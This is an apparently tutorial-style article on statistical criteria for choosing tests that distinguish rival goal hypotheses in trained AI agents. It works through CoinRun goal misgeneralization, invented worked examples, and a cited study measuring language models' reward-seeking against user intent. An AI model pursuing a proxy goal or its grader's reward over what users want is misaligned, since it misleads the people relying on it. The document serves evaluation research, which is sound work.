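# Design criteria for choosing behavioral tests between rival goal hypotheses

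## Picking a test when several goals fit the same behavior

A design criterion is a formula that scores each candidate test, so that an experimenter can run the highest-scoring one next. Experimenters need one when several explanations fit everything they have seen so far. The classical criteria come from chemical kinetics and, later, pharmacology, where the rival explanations were mechanisms rather than goals. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, worked out how to choose the next experiment when theory suggests several mechanisms. Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener (2018), in *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches*, addressed the same problem for rival accounts of what the body does to a drug.

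An experimenter studying a trained AI agent does not know what goal it pursues. A test is a situation or prompt the experimenter gives the agent to see how it responds. A goal hypothesis is a possible account of what the agent pursues, precise enough to predict its behavior in a test. A test helps only if the hypotheses predict different behavior, and an agent that acts partly at random can make even those differences hard to detect.

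### How training leaves several goals standing

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behavior so that it collects more of a numerical reward. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result in a replication.

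Watching the agent in its training levels could not have revealed this, because "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" called for the same moves in all of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy, or way of acting, that is best for the unintended "proxy" goal is also best for the intended one. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount. The paper also proves that including a few distinguishing levels in training does not guarantee that the agent will pursue the intended goal. Suppose total reward is scaled from 0 to 1 and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best achievable average. If distinguishing levels make up at most a fraction ε of the training levels, some policy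 that meets this standard will pursue the proxy after deployment. The proof shows only that this can happen. In practice, a few distinguishing levels may help a lot. Langosco and colleagues got much better behavior after they placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels.

More data of the same kind does not help either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several reward functions can fit a data source equally well even when the data are infinite. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 lead to the same best behavior in every possible environment, because they only shift and rescale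 the original values. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and no test can remove it. The troublesome kind, which they call experimental unidentifiability, occurs when two goals recommend the same behavior in the environments tried so far but different behavior in others. They proved that an experimenter who can set the environment's dynamics at will can eliminate it with a small number of well-chosen environments. The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the experimenter can see what it would do in every state. Real agents make mistakes, and experimenters usually see a limited number of runs.

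Moving the coin was a well-chosen test, but it did not distinguish between two goals. The agent that ran past the coin might have been heading right or toward the wall at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals with a wall that the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

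What the experimenter records matters as much as where the coin is. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline that cycled at random through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. A collected coin is therefore weak evidence that the agent seeks coins. Even if a true coin-seeker never missed, one collected coin would favor the coin goal by only about 1.8 to 1. After missing the coin, the agent stood jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, which was stronger evidence about its goal. Researchers now build tests for language models on the same principle. For example, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) sets what a model's grader rewards against what its user or developer wants.

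### From a goal to a prediction

A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. When more than one action has a positive probability, the policy is stochastic, and it is normal for the same situation to produce different actions on different runs. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Some of the variation may come from differences between mazes rather than from chance in the policy, but either way a single run could have led to the wrong conclusion.

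A goal hypothesis therefore has to supply a predicted action distribution: the probabilities of the agent's possible responses in a given test. Write $p(y \mid g, t)$ for the probability of response $y$ in test $t$ if the agent has goal $g$. The goal alone does not fix these numbers. They also depend on how well the agent pursues it, and a common assumption is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which Skalse and colleagues write as

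$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta A(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta A(s,a'))}.$$

Here $A(s,a)$ measures how far action $a$ in state $s$ falls short of the best action, in expected reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. If the agent chooses between two actions whose values differ by one unit, it picks the better one with probability 0.70 when $\beta = 0.85$ and 0.95 when $\beta = 3$. The experimenter wants to know only the goal, but the predictions also depend on $\beta$, so $\beta$ is a nuisance parameter.

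### Beliefs, entropy and divergence

The prior is the probability that the experimenter gives each goal before seeing a test result, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(g \mid y, t) = \frac{P(g)\, p(y \mid g, t)}{\sum_h P(h)\, p(y \mid h, t)}.$$

The experimenter multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of the observed behavior under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Langosco and colleagues give the same rule for the objectives an agent might have learned. They warn that a sensible prior over objectives is hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. A short list of goals makes the computation easier, but the experimenter still has to choose a prior.

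Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out a distribution is. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A distribution over two goals has an entropy of 0.693 nats when each goal has probability 0.5, and 0.325 nats when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Entropy is highest when all the goals are equally probable and falls towards zero as one of them nears certainty.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same responses:

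$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

*A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) explains the divergence $D(p \,\|\, q)$ as the amount by which one observation raises, on average, the log-likelihood ratio in favor of $p$ over $q$ when $p$ is true. (The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under $p$ divided by its probability under $q$.) Swapping $p$ and $q$ can change the value. If $p$ gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $q$ gives them 0.5 each, $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.368 nats and $D(q \,\|\, p)$ is 0.511. $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is infinite if $q$ rules out a response that $p$ allows, because observing that response would refute $q$.

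### Two goals and four tests

An invented example lets us compare the criteria. The agent's goal is either the coin (goal A) or the right-hand end of the level (goal B), each with a prior of 0.5. Each test is a new level with a marked exit, and the experimenter records only whether the agent takes that exit.

| Test | Probability of taking the exit under A (coin) | Probability of taking the exit under B (right-hand end) |
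|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 0.10 |

Test 1 is worthless because anything the agent does multiplies both priors by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. The other three tests provide some information, but their ranking depends on the criterion.

Suppose the experimenter runs test 3 and the agent takes the exit. Goal A contributes 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and goal B contributes 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. Their sum, 0.16, is the probability of this response before the test. Dividing each contribution by the sum gives posteriors of 0.0625 for goal A (the coin) and 0.9375 for goal B (the right-hand end). If the agent doesn't take the exit, the contributions are 0.49 and 0.35, and the posteriors are 0.583 and 0.417. The test therefore has a 16% chance of nearly settling the question and otherwise barely shifts the odds.

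The two possible posteriors for the coin, weighted by how often they occur, average to 0.16 × 0.0625 + 0.84 × 0.583 = 0.5, which is the prior. The same is true of any test, so an experimenter who trusts the predictions cannot expect the result to move their beliefs towards a particular goal on average. A useful score therefore has to measure how far the result is likely to move beliefs in either direction.

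### The parts of a criterion

The basic principle is to run the next experiment where the models' predictions differ most. *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018) traces this principle to a 1965 paper by Hunter and Reiner. To turn it into a number, an experimenter has to decide five things.

1. A prediction for each goal. In engineering this is typically a bell curve around an expected measurement. For an agent with a few possible responses it is a set of probabilities, as in the table above.
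2. A measure of the difference between two predictions. Hunter and Reiner used the squared distance between expected measurements. Box and Hill objected that this ignores how noisy the measurements are and how uncertain the predictions are, and their own criterion uses KL divergence in both directions.
3. A rule for combining pairs of goals. Ten goals make 45 pairs, and Meeter and colleagues note that an experiment which is good for rejecting one alternative may be poor for another. The experimenter can add up the differences, weight each pair by the probabilities of its two goals, or look only at the pair that the test separates worst. The last option leads to a max-min design, which makes the worst-separated pair as well separated as possible.
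4. A treatment of nuisance parameters such as $\beta$. One can plug in a best guess or average over the plausible values, and a test that looks decisive for a competent agent may look weak for a clumsy one.
5. A rule for several tests. The experimenter may choose them one at a time and update after each, or commit to a whole batch. In a batch, two high-scoring tests may turn out to supply the same information twice.

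Many of the classical criteria fit a single template,

$$S(t) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, d\big(p_i(\cdot \mid t),\, p_j(\cdot \mid t)\big),$$

where $d$ is the measure of difference and $w_{ij}$ the weight on the pair of goals $i$ and $j$. Expected information gain, the average fall in entropy that a test should bring, deals with all the goals at once instead.

### Two assumptions

The first assumption is that the true goal is on the list. Atkinson (1970), in *Tests for Discrimination Between Models*, distinguishes the question "given that one of these models is true, which is it?" from whether the models fit the data differently at all, and observes that Box and Hill's analysis assumes one of the models is true. This assumption can be false without any visible sign, because posterior probabilities add up to one whether or not any goal on the list is right. If an agent wants to reach the wall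 but the list holds only the coin and the right-hand end, the posterior for "right-hand end" could still come close to one. In pharmacology, Olofsson and colleagues describe a partial safeguard, which is to check each model against the data separately and discard any that fits badly, even if none remain. For claims about misaligned behavior in AI models, researchers following the checklist in *Position* (2026) write down two to five other plausible explanations, such as role-play or confusion, which makes an omission less likely but cannot rule it out.

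The other assumption is that repeated trials are independent, so once the goal and the test are fixed, the outcome of one run doesn't affect the next. Box and Hill's chemical example, as restated in *An approach for finding fully Bayesian optimal designs* (2016), also assumes independent errors from run to run, with four rival models that each have a prior of 1/4. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a repeated trial is a fresh response to the same prompt, and the *Position* checklist includes collecting several of these per prompt. Independence lets the experimenter multiply the probabilities of the separate runs. If the agent takes the exit twice in test 2, the likelihood is 0.7² = 0.49 under the coin goal and 0.3² = 0.09 under its rival, and the posterior for the coin rises from 0.70 after one run to 0.845 after two. If the second run just repeats the first, say because the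 agent remembers what it did, the posterior should stay at 0.70.

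## Expected information gain over a finite list of goals

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) used Claude Shannon's information theory to score how far an experiment is likely to move beliefs. The score is the entropy of the beliefs before the experiment minus the expected entropy afterwards. Lindley applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Statisticians now call this score expected information gain (EIG), and information theorists call it the mutual information between the goal and the response.

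### Two forms of the same score

Write $P(g)$ for the prior on goal $g$, and

$$m(y \mid t) = \sum_g P(g)\, p(y \mid g, t)$$

for the averaged prediction, which is the probability of response $y$ to someone who does not know the goal. (In test 3 the averaged prediction for taking the exit is 0.16.) Lindley's definition is then

$$\mathrm{EIG}(t) = H(P) - \sum_y m(y \mid t)\, H\big(P(\cdot \mid y, t)\big).$$

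To reach the second form, write both entropies as sums over every combination of goal and response:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(t) = \sum_g \sum_y P(g)\, p(y \mid g, t) \log \frac{P(g \mid y, t)}{P(g)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of posterior to prior equals $p(y \mid g, t) / m(y \mid t)$. Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{EIG}(t) = H\big(m(\cdot \mid t)\big) - \sum_g P(g)\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid g, t)\big).$$

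The first term measures how unpredictable the response is when the goal is unknown. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be, on average, if the experimenter knew the goal. This remaining unpredictability comes from the policy's own randomness. The difference between the two terms is the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the goal.

EIG is never negative, but a single result can leave the experimenter less certain than before. If the prior for the coin is 0.9 and the agent takes the exit in test 3, the posterior for the coin falls to 0.375 and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.662 nats. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argues that such a result is still informative because it indicates that the prior was concentrated in the wrong place. DeGroot would measure the information in a single result by the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, which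 is 0.817 nats here. This divergence is never negative, and its average over the possible results is EIG.

### Computing it

The second form needs only a table of predicted probabilities, with a row for each goal and a column for each response, so the experimenter does not have to compute a posterior for a result that may not occur.

1. For each goal, find the probability of every possible response to the test.
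2. Multiply each row by the goal's prior and add up the columns to get the averaged prediction.
3. Calculate the entropy of the averaged prediction and of each row.
4. Subtract the prior-weighted average of the row entropies from the entropy of the averaged prediction.
5. Do the same for every other test and run the one with the highest score. Then replace the prior with the posterior and return to step 2.

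With $M$ tests, $n$ goals and $K$ responses, steps 2 to 4 take a number of operations proportional to $MnK$. A thousand tests, ten goals and four responses make 40,000 table entries, which a computer can process easily. Step 1 usually takes the most effort, because someone has to work out how an agent with each goal would act in each test.

EIG is hard to compute mainly when the unknowns vary continuously. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain that the averaged prediction then needs its own estimate for every simulated outcome. In the standard nested method, the mean squared error shrinks no faster than the computing budget to the power −2/3. With a finite list of goals, the averaged prediction is a short sum over the goals. This helps even when there are too many responses to list, such as the 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten moves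 with four options each. The experimenter can draw a goal from the prior, simulate a sequence under it, record $\log\,[p(y \mid g, t)/m(y \mid t)]$, and average over many repetitions. Free-text answers raise further estimation problems.

### A divergence with a ceiling

Grouping the double sum by goal gives

$$\mathrm{EIG}(t) = \sum_g P(g)\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid g, t) \,\|\, m(\cdot \mid t)\big).$$

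Expected information gain is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the goals' predictions, weighted by the goals' prior probabilities. It compares each prediction with their weighted average, $m(y \mid t)$, whereas the template for the classical criteria compares predictions in pairs. Each goal contributes to that average with weight $P(g)$, so $p(y \mid g, t)$ is at most $1/P(g)$ times $m(y \mid t)$. The score therefore stays finite even when one goal rules out a response that another allows.

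Both entropy forms subtract a quantity that cannot be negative, so EIG cannot exceed the entropy of the prior or the entropy of the averaged prediction. A test with two possible responses can therefore provide at most log 2 = 0.693 nats. Ten equally probable goals have an entropy of 2.303 nats, so no fixed set of three two-response tests is guaranteed to identify the true goal.

### Scoring the four tests

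The table applies the second form to the four invented tests, with a prior of 0.5 on each goal. The last column gives the chance of naming the wrong goal after one trial, for a later comparison.

| Test | Entropy of averaged prediction | Average entropy of the two predictions | EIG (nats) | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.30 |
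| 3 | 0.440 | 0.354 | 0.085 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.199 | 0.163 | 0.036 | 0.45 |

(The EIG column uses unrounded entropies.)

Test 3 scores slightly higher than test 2, although its two probabilities are only 0.28 apart and those of test 2 are 0.40 apart, because a difference between small probabilities can provide strong evidence. In test 3 the exit is 15 times as probable under the right-hand-end goal as under the coin goal, whereas in test 2 either response favors one goal by only 2.33 to 1. Test 2 lowers the entropy by 0.082 nats whatever the agent does. Test 3 lowers it by 0.459 nats in the 16% of cases where the agent takes the exit and by 0.014 nats otherwise, so most of its score comes from a response that probably won't happen. Test 4 is an extreme case of this. An exit there would make it almost certain that the agent is heading for the right-hand end, but has only a 5% chance of happening.

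Test 3's lead of 0.003 nats is too small to rely on. If the coin-seeker took the exit in test 3 with probability 0.03 instead of 0.02, the test's score would drop to 0.075 and test 2 would be ahead. Few predictions about a trained agent are accurate to one percentage point. The scores also depend on the prior.

### Noise and additivity

Test 1 shows the main advantage of EIG for agents that act partly at random. The two possible responses are equally likely, but all of this unpredictability comes from randomness in the agent's policy, and the subtraction removes it. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) sets the zero point for any measure of information at experiments like this one, whose results have the same distribution under every hypothesis.

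If every goal fixed the response completely, the subtracted term would be zero and EIG would equal the entropy of the averaged prediction. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) uses this shortcut. Its players build arrangements of colored pieces to discover a hidden rule, and the shortcut is valid because each candidate rule gives a definite yes or no for any arrangement. The study scored proposed arrangements against up to 20 rules that fitted the examples so far. After about ten examples, two kinds of agent built on GPT-5 mini were proposing arrangements with almost no expected information gain, and random arrangements scored better. One of these agents chose the best of ten candidates using its own list of hypotheses and still ranked low, which the study attributes to a poor list. The shortcut would be a mistake for an agent with a stochastic policy, because it would tie test 1 with test 2 at the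 top of the table.

EIG also adds up over successive tests. One run of test 2 has an EIG of 0.0823 nats. A second run adds 0.0694 nats on average, less than the first because the first has resolved some of the uncertainty. The total, 0.1517 nats, equals the EIG of the two runs treated as a single test. Rainforth and colleagues give the general result for sequences in which each test may depend on earlier responses, but they note that choosing the highest-scoring test at each step may not produce the best sequence.

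Additivity is convenient, but it isn't a reason to choose EIG over its rivals. DeGroot proved that it holds for a whole family of measures, although statisticians had thought it distinguished Lindley's measure from others. Each measure in the family starts from a decision and scores a test by how much better the experimenter can expect to do on that decision after the test than with their present beliefs. The family also includes the measure based on the chance of naming the right goal.

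### Differences that affect no decision

EIG measures how well a test separates all the goals on the list, whether or not the experimenter cares about the differences. Suppose the list contains the coin, the right-hand end and the wall, each with a prior of 1/3, and the experimenter will release the agent only if it seeks the coin. In test X, an agent seeking the right-hand end always takes the exit, a wall-seeker never does, and a coin-seeker does half the time. In test Y, a coin-seeker takes the exit with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.1. EIG is 0.462 nats for test X and 0.332 for test Y, but test X leaves the probability of the coin goal at 1/3 whatever the agent does, so it cannot help with the release decision.

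One remedy is to measure information about a different quantity. Rainforth and colleagues note that EIG can be defined for almost any quantity of interest. They describe a similar complaint in machine learning, where researchers often score data by the information it provides about a model's parameters when they care about the model's predictions. The experimenter can merge the two unwanted goals into one class and average their predictions. Test X then scores zero, because a coin-seeker and the merged class both take the exit half the time, while Test Y still scores 0.332 nats. This remedy works only if the experimenter knows in advance which distinctions matter.

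### Scoring by the chance of naming the wrong goal

A more direct alternative is to score a test by how often the experimenter would name the wrong goal after seeing the result. The best policy is to name the goal with the highest posterior, which gives an expected error of

$$\mathrm{Err}(t) = 1 - \sum_y \max_g P(g)\, p(y \mid g, t).$$

For two equally probable goals and two possible responses, the error is (1 − d)/2, where d is the difference between the probabilities that the two goals assign to the same response. Test 2 has an error of (1 − 0.40)/2 = 0.30, and test 3 has an error of (1 − 0.28)/2 = 0.36. Test 2 is the better choice for an experimenter who has one trial and must then name a goal.

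In DeGroot's framework, the two criteria differ only in the decision they assume. Under expected error, the experimenter names one goal and earns a point if it is right. Under EIG, the experimenter reports a probability for every goal and earns the logarithm of the probability given to the true one, so EIG rewards well-founded confidence as well as a correct guess. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) also derives EIG from this logarithmic scoring rule.

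The choice of criterion matters only for some pairs of tests. If an experimenter could reproduce the behavior of a second test by adding randomness to the response to the first, without knowing the goal, then every measure in the family scores the first test at least as high as the second. The two criteria rank tests 2 and 3 in opposite orders, so neither test can be reproduced from the other in this way.

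The advantage of test 2 also disappears with a second trial. Two runs of test 3 bring the expected error down to 0.265, but two runs of test 2 leave it at 0.30 because the second run cannot improve the guess. If the second run agrees with the first, the experimenter names the same goal as before, and if it disagrees, the odds return to even. The second run still has an EIG of 0.0694 nats because it changes how confident the experimenter should be, and later tests can build on that. Expected error therefore suits the last test before a decision, while EIG is the safer choice when more tests are still to come.

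### A trial on simulated planners

Researchers are still finding new uses for EIG. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025), a simulated agent chooses the actions from which it expects to learn most about which of several rules governs a puzzle. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the problem of testing an agent, since it uses EIG to choose environments that would reveal how simulated agents plan, rather than what they want.

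In their task, the agent faces a tree of hidden rewards. It loses one point for each reward it uncovers, then picks a path through the tree. The researchers wanted to infer whether the agent looks one, two or three steps ahead, and they gave each possibility a prior of 1/3. The agents chose actions partly at random, using a Boltzmann-type rule. The candidate environments were five trees with two branches at each fork. For each tree, the researchers simulated sets of five runs, calculated the exact posterior for every set, and averaged the information gained.

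| Depth of tree | EIG (nats) | Planning horizon identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 0.258 | 60.0% |
| 4 | 0.394 | 64.7% |
| 5 | 0.495 | 69.3% |
| 6 | 0.522 | 72.0% |

Identifying the goal with certainty would require log 3 = 1.099 nats, so five runs, even on the best tree, provide a little less than half the information needed.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the tree with the highest EIG need not be the one that best identifies the agent. Their main evidence is a separate check in which the depth-5 tree identified every horizon and the depth-6 tree only two thirds of them. That check looks too small to support the conclusion. Its success rates are all multiples of one third, as they would be with one set of runs per horizon, and a supplementary table also lists a perfect score for the depth-6 tree. In the larger simulations, shown above, ranking the trees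 by EIG and by identification rate gives the same order. The rankings differ slightly in an extended comparison with ten runs per set, where a three-branched tree of depth 4 had a lower EIG than the depth-6 tree (0.663 against 0.739) but identified 85.3% of horizons against 82.7%, a difference of two of the 75 sets run on each tree.

The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the scores, which avoids repeating the exact calculation for each new environment. In a version of the task where the agents' memory was also unknown, both the network and the rule "choose the largest tree" ranked the four candidate trees correctly, so these trees cannot show how much the calculation improves on a rule of thumb. In the same version, the largest tree, with depth 5, gave the most information for five of the six types of agent, but trees of depth 3 or 4 gave the most information per click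 for all six. EIG does not include the time or money a test takes, so an experimenter has to account for these separately when every step adds to them.

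## The Box–Hill criterion and its descendants

Box and Hill wanted to maximize expected information gain but had no practical way to compute it for their chemical mechanisms. Each mechanism predicts a bell curve of possible measurements, so averaging the predictions gives a mixture of bell curves. Hoffmann writes in *Numerical Aspects of Uncertainty in the Design of Optimal Experiments* that the entropy of such a mixture seems to have no closed formula. Numerical integration is possible, but a search for the best experiment would have to repeat it many times. Box and Hill therefore maximized an upper bound, which only requires comparing mechanisms in pairs.

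### Deriving the bound

Expected information gain is the prior-weighted average of $D(p_g \,\|\, m)$, where $m$ is the averaged prediction. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence from a mixture is at most the average of the divergences from its parts:

$$D(p_g \,\|\, m) \le \sum_h P(h)\, D(p_g \,\|\, p_h).$$

Multiply both sides by $P(g)$ and add up over the goals. The terms with $g = h$ are zero, and every other pair appears once in each direction, which gives the Box–Hill criterion:

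$$B(t) = \sum_{g<h} P(g)P(h)\,\big[D(p_g \,\|\, p_h) + D(p_h \,\|\, p_g)\big].$$

Meeter and colleagues thought it strange to maximize an upper bound rather than a lower one. A loose bound still ranks the tests correctly if it exceeds the true gain by the same factor for every test. This is roughly true when the goals make similar predictions, because the bound is then close to twice the true gain, whatever the test and the prior. When the predictions are far apart, the factor varies from test to test, and this can change which test ranks first.

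### The Gaussian form

Suppose mechanism $i$ predicts a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $v_i$. The variance combines measurement noise with uncertainty about the mechanism's own parameters. The criterion becomes

$$B = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i<j} P_i P_j \left[\frac{(v_i - v_j)^2}{v_i v_j} + (\mu_i-\mu_j)^2\left(\frac{1}{v_i}+\frac{1}{v_j}\right)\right].$$

The second term in the brackets is the squared gap between the means, scaled by the uncertainty of each prediction. The first depends only on the variances, so it can be large even when the means agree. If two equally probable mechanisms predict the same mean with variances of 1 and 9, the score is 0.889 nats, which is more than the maximum of 0.693 nats that any experiment could provide about two hypotheses. The formula is still in use. *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (Yousefi, Pronzato and colleagues,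 2022) uses the same two terms to choose each new observation when comparing two statistical models of a random surface.

*A new approach for sequential experimental design for model discrimination* (Schwaab, Silva and colleagues, 2006) reports a 1983 objection by Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti that the variance term can favor experiments where the mechanisms differ in uncertainty but not in expected results. The objection is fair in chemistry, where a large variance may only mean that the parameters are badly estimated. In an agent, however, a difference in spread can be a real difference in behavior. Suppose a level has left, middle and right exits, numbered −1, 0 and 1. An agent with one goal nearly always takes the middle exit, and an agent with another goal goes left or right equally often. Both goals predict a mean of 0, but a few runs would tell them apart.

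### Rare actions and improbable goals

For the four invented tests, with a prior of 0.5 on each goal, the Box–Hill scores are 0, 0.169, 0.213 and 0.290 nats. The criterion picks test 4, although that test's true gain of 0.036 nats is less than half that of test 2 or test 3. The score, which is an upper bound on the true gain, is 2.1 times that gain for test 2, 2.5 times for test 3 and 8.1 times for test 4.

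The reason is that a coin-seeker takes the exit in test 4 with a probability of only 0.000001. An agent heading for the right-hand end takes it with probability 0.10, so the likelihood ratio for that response is 100,000 to 1. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 11.5, so this one response adds 0.10 × 11.5 = 1.15 to the divergence. Expected information gain instead uses the ratio of 0.10 to the averaged prediction of 0.05, which is only 2. Once a response has moved an experimenter from even odds to 99% certainty, little uncertainty is left to remove, so stronger evidence barely raises the gain. The Box–Hill score, however, rises by about 0.058 nats each time the coin-seeker's probability falls by a factor of ten, and it is infinite when that probability is zero. Expected information gain rises only from 0.033 nats at a probability of 0.001 to 0.036 at zero.

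This matters for goal hypotheses because the smallest probabilities they assign are usually guesses. A Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 3$ takes an action worth 4.6 units less than the alternative about once in a million choices. Checking that figure would take millions of runs, so probably nobody has done it, and a slightly different $\beta$ would change the figure several-fold.

One repair is to set a minimum probability, or floor, for every response under every goal. A floor of 0.01 cuts test 4's score to 0.054 and a floor of 0.001 cuts it to 0.117, and in both cases the criterion picks test 3 instead. With a floor of 0.00001, the score is 0.233 and the criterion picks test 4 again. The choice of floor therefore determines which test the criterion picks, so it should reflect how often the agent acts out of character.

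Improbable goals cause a similar problem. Meeter and colleagues warned that the criterion may favor experiments that are very informative about hypotheses the data have almost ruled out. Long episodes make this more likely, because the divergences add up over the agent's moves. Suppose the coin and the right-hand end each have a probability of 0.4995 and the wall has 0.001. In a test of 50 independent moves, a wall-seeker turns back with probability 0.9 at each move, and an agent with either of the other goals turns back with probability 0.1. The test cannot separate the two leading goals and provides at most 0.008 nats of information, but its Box–Hill score is 0.176, higher than test 2's 0.169.

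The gap between the bound and the true gain shrinks as one hypothesis becomes highly probable, as Meeter and colleagues expected, but the gain shrinks too. If the coin's prior is 0.01, the bound for test 4 is 0.0115 nats and the true gain is 0.0010 nats, so the bound is 11 times the true gain.

### Squared differences and ratios

Hunter and Reiner's criterion adds up the squared differences $(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2$ over the pairs. If the experimenter records an exit as 1 and anything else as 0, the means are the exit probabilities, and tests 2, 3 and 4 score 0.160, 0.078 and 0.010. With two equally probable goals and two responses, this criterion always agrees with expected error, because both depend only on the gap between the probabilities. With more responses it can miss a great deal; for example, it gives the level with three exits a score of zero.

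Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti divided the squared difference by the prediction error. For two hypotheses their score is

$$\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{v_i+v_j},$$

so a difference in variance earns nothing by itself. If each goal's variance is that of a yes-or-no response, tests 2, 3 and 4 score 0.381, 0.341 and 0.111. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti also gave a stopping rule, which ends the experiments when the best available score is below the number of quantities measured, here one. That rule suits a precise instrument. Applied to an agent, it would reject all four tests, although enough repetitions of test 2 would identify the goal.

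They also objected that Box and Hill's procedure can produce different model probabilities when the same data arrive in a different order. This happens because the chemist refits the parameters between updates. The problem does not arise for a list of goals with fixed predictions, because the product of the likelihoods is the same in any order.

Schwaab and colleagues multiplied the ratio by $(P_iP_j)^Z$, where a larger $Z$ concentrates the experiments on the most probable models. In a test with 13 models of the water–gas shift reaction, identifying the true model took 11 further experiments with $Z = 0$, 8 with $Z = 1$ and 9 with $Z = 5$. Each figure comes from a single simulated sequence, so the difference between 8 and 9 means little. Schwaab, Monteiro and Pinto (2008), in *Sequential experimental design for model discrimination*, later pointed out that a new experiment also improves the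 parameter estimates, so a score based on the old variances understates how well the models will separate.

### Groups of models

In 2010 Michalik and co-workers raised a different objection, which Olofsson and colleagues describe. When four models fall into two pairs with similar predictions, the Box–Hill and Buzzi-Ferraris criteria tend to choose an experiment that separates the pairs widely but cannot separate the models within each pair. Michalik's alternative uses Akaike weights, which rate models by how well they fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. It asks what weight model $i$ would receive if the measurement fell exactly on its own predicted mean:

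$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2/v_i + k_i - k_j\big)},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of parameters in model $i$. The score is the average of these weights over the prior. A yes-or-no response never falls on a mean of 0.7, so the formula fits agents poorly. It also divides by $v_i$, which is almost zero for a goal that makes an action almost certain. As a result it gives the four tests 0.500, 0.594, 0.714 and 0.757, and picks test 4.

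Buzzi-Ferraris replied that separating two groups completely can be better than separating every model partially. With discrete responses, expected information gain can be used to decide which is better in each case. With four equally probable goals, a test that splits them perfectly into two pairs provides 0.693 nats. In another test, each goal has its own exit, and the agent takes its goal's exit with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. This test provides 0.446 nats when $q = 0.7$ and 0.951 when $q = 0.9$, so the better test depends on how reliably the agent acts.

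Olofsson and colleagues proposed a criterion that keeps the structure of expected information gain but uses the quadratic Rényi entropy, $-\log \sum_y p(y)^2$. This Jensen–Rényi criterion has a closed formula for mixtures of bell curves. They also dealt with models that exist only as simulation programs, as many in pharmacology do. The classical formulas need derivatives of a model's predictions, which such programs may not supply. They therefore fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve that includes an estimate of its own uncertainty, to sampled runs of the program and took the derivatives from that. They report that an earlier sampling method took six days to compute two sets of predictions for four models, while a drug experiment takes about one to four days.

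The Rényi entropy is convenient for continuous measurements but can badly misrank tests with discrete actions. Suppose an agent with one goal always takes exit 1, and an agent with another goal picks evenly among 20 other exits. A single run identifies the goal, so the expected information gain is the full 0.693 nats. Yet the Jensen–Rényi score is −0.160, lower than the 0 that a worthless test would get.

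### Hoffmann's two alternatives to the bound

Hoffmann wanted scores that would not overstate the gain, and derived two. The first is

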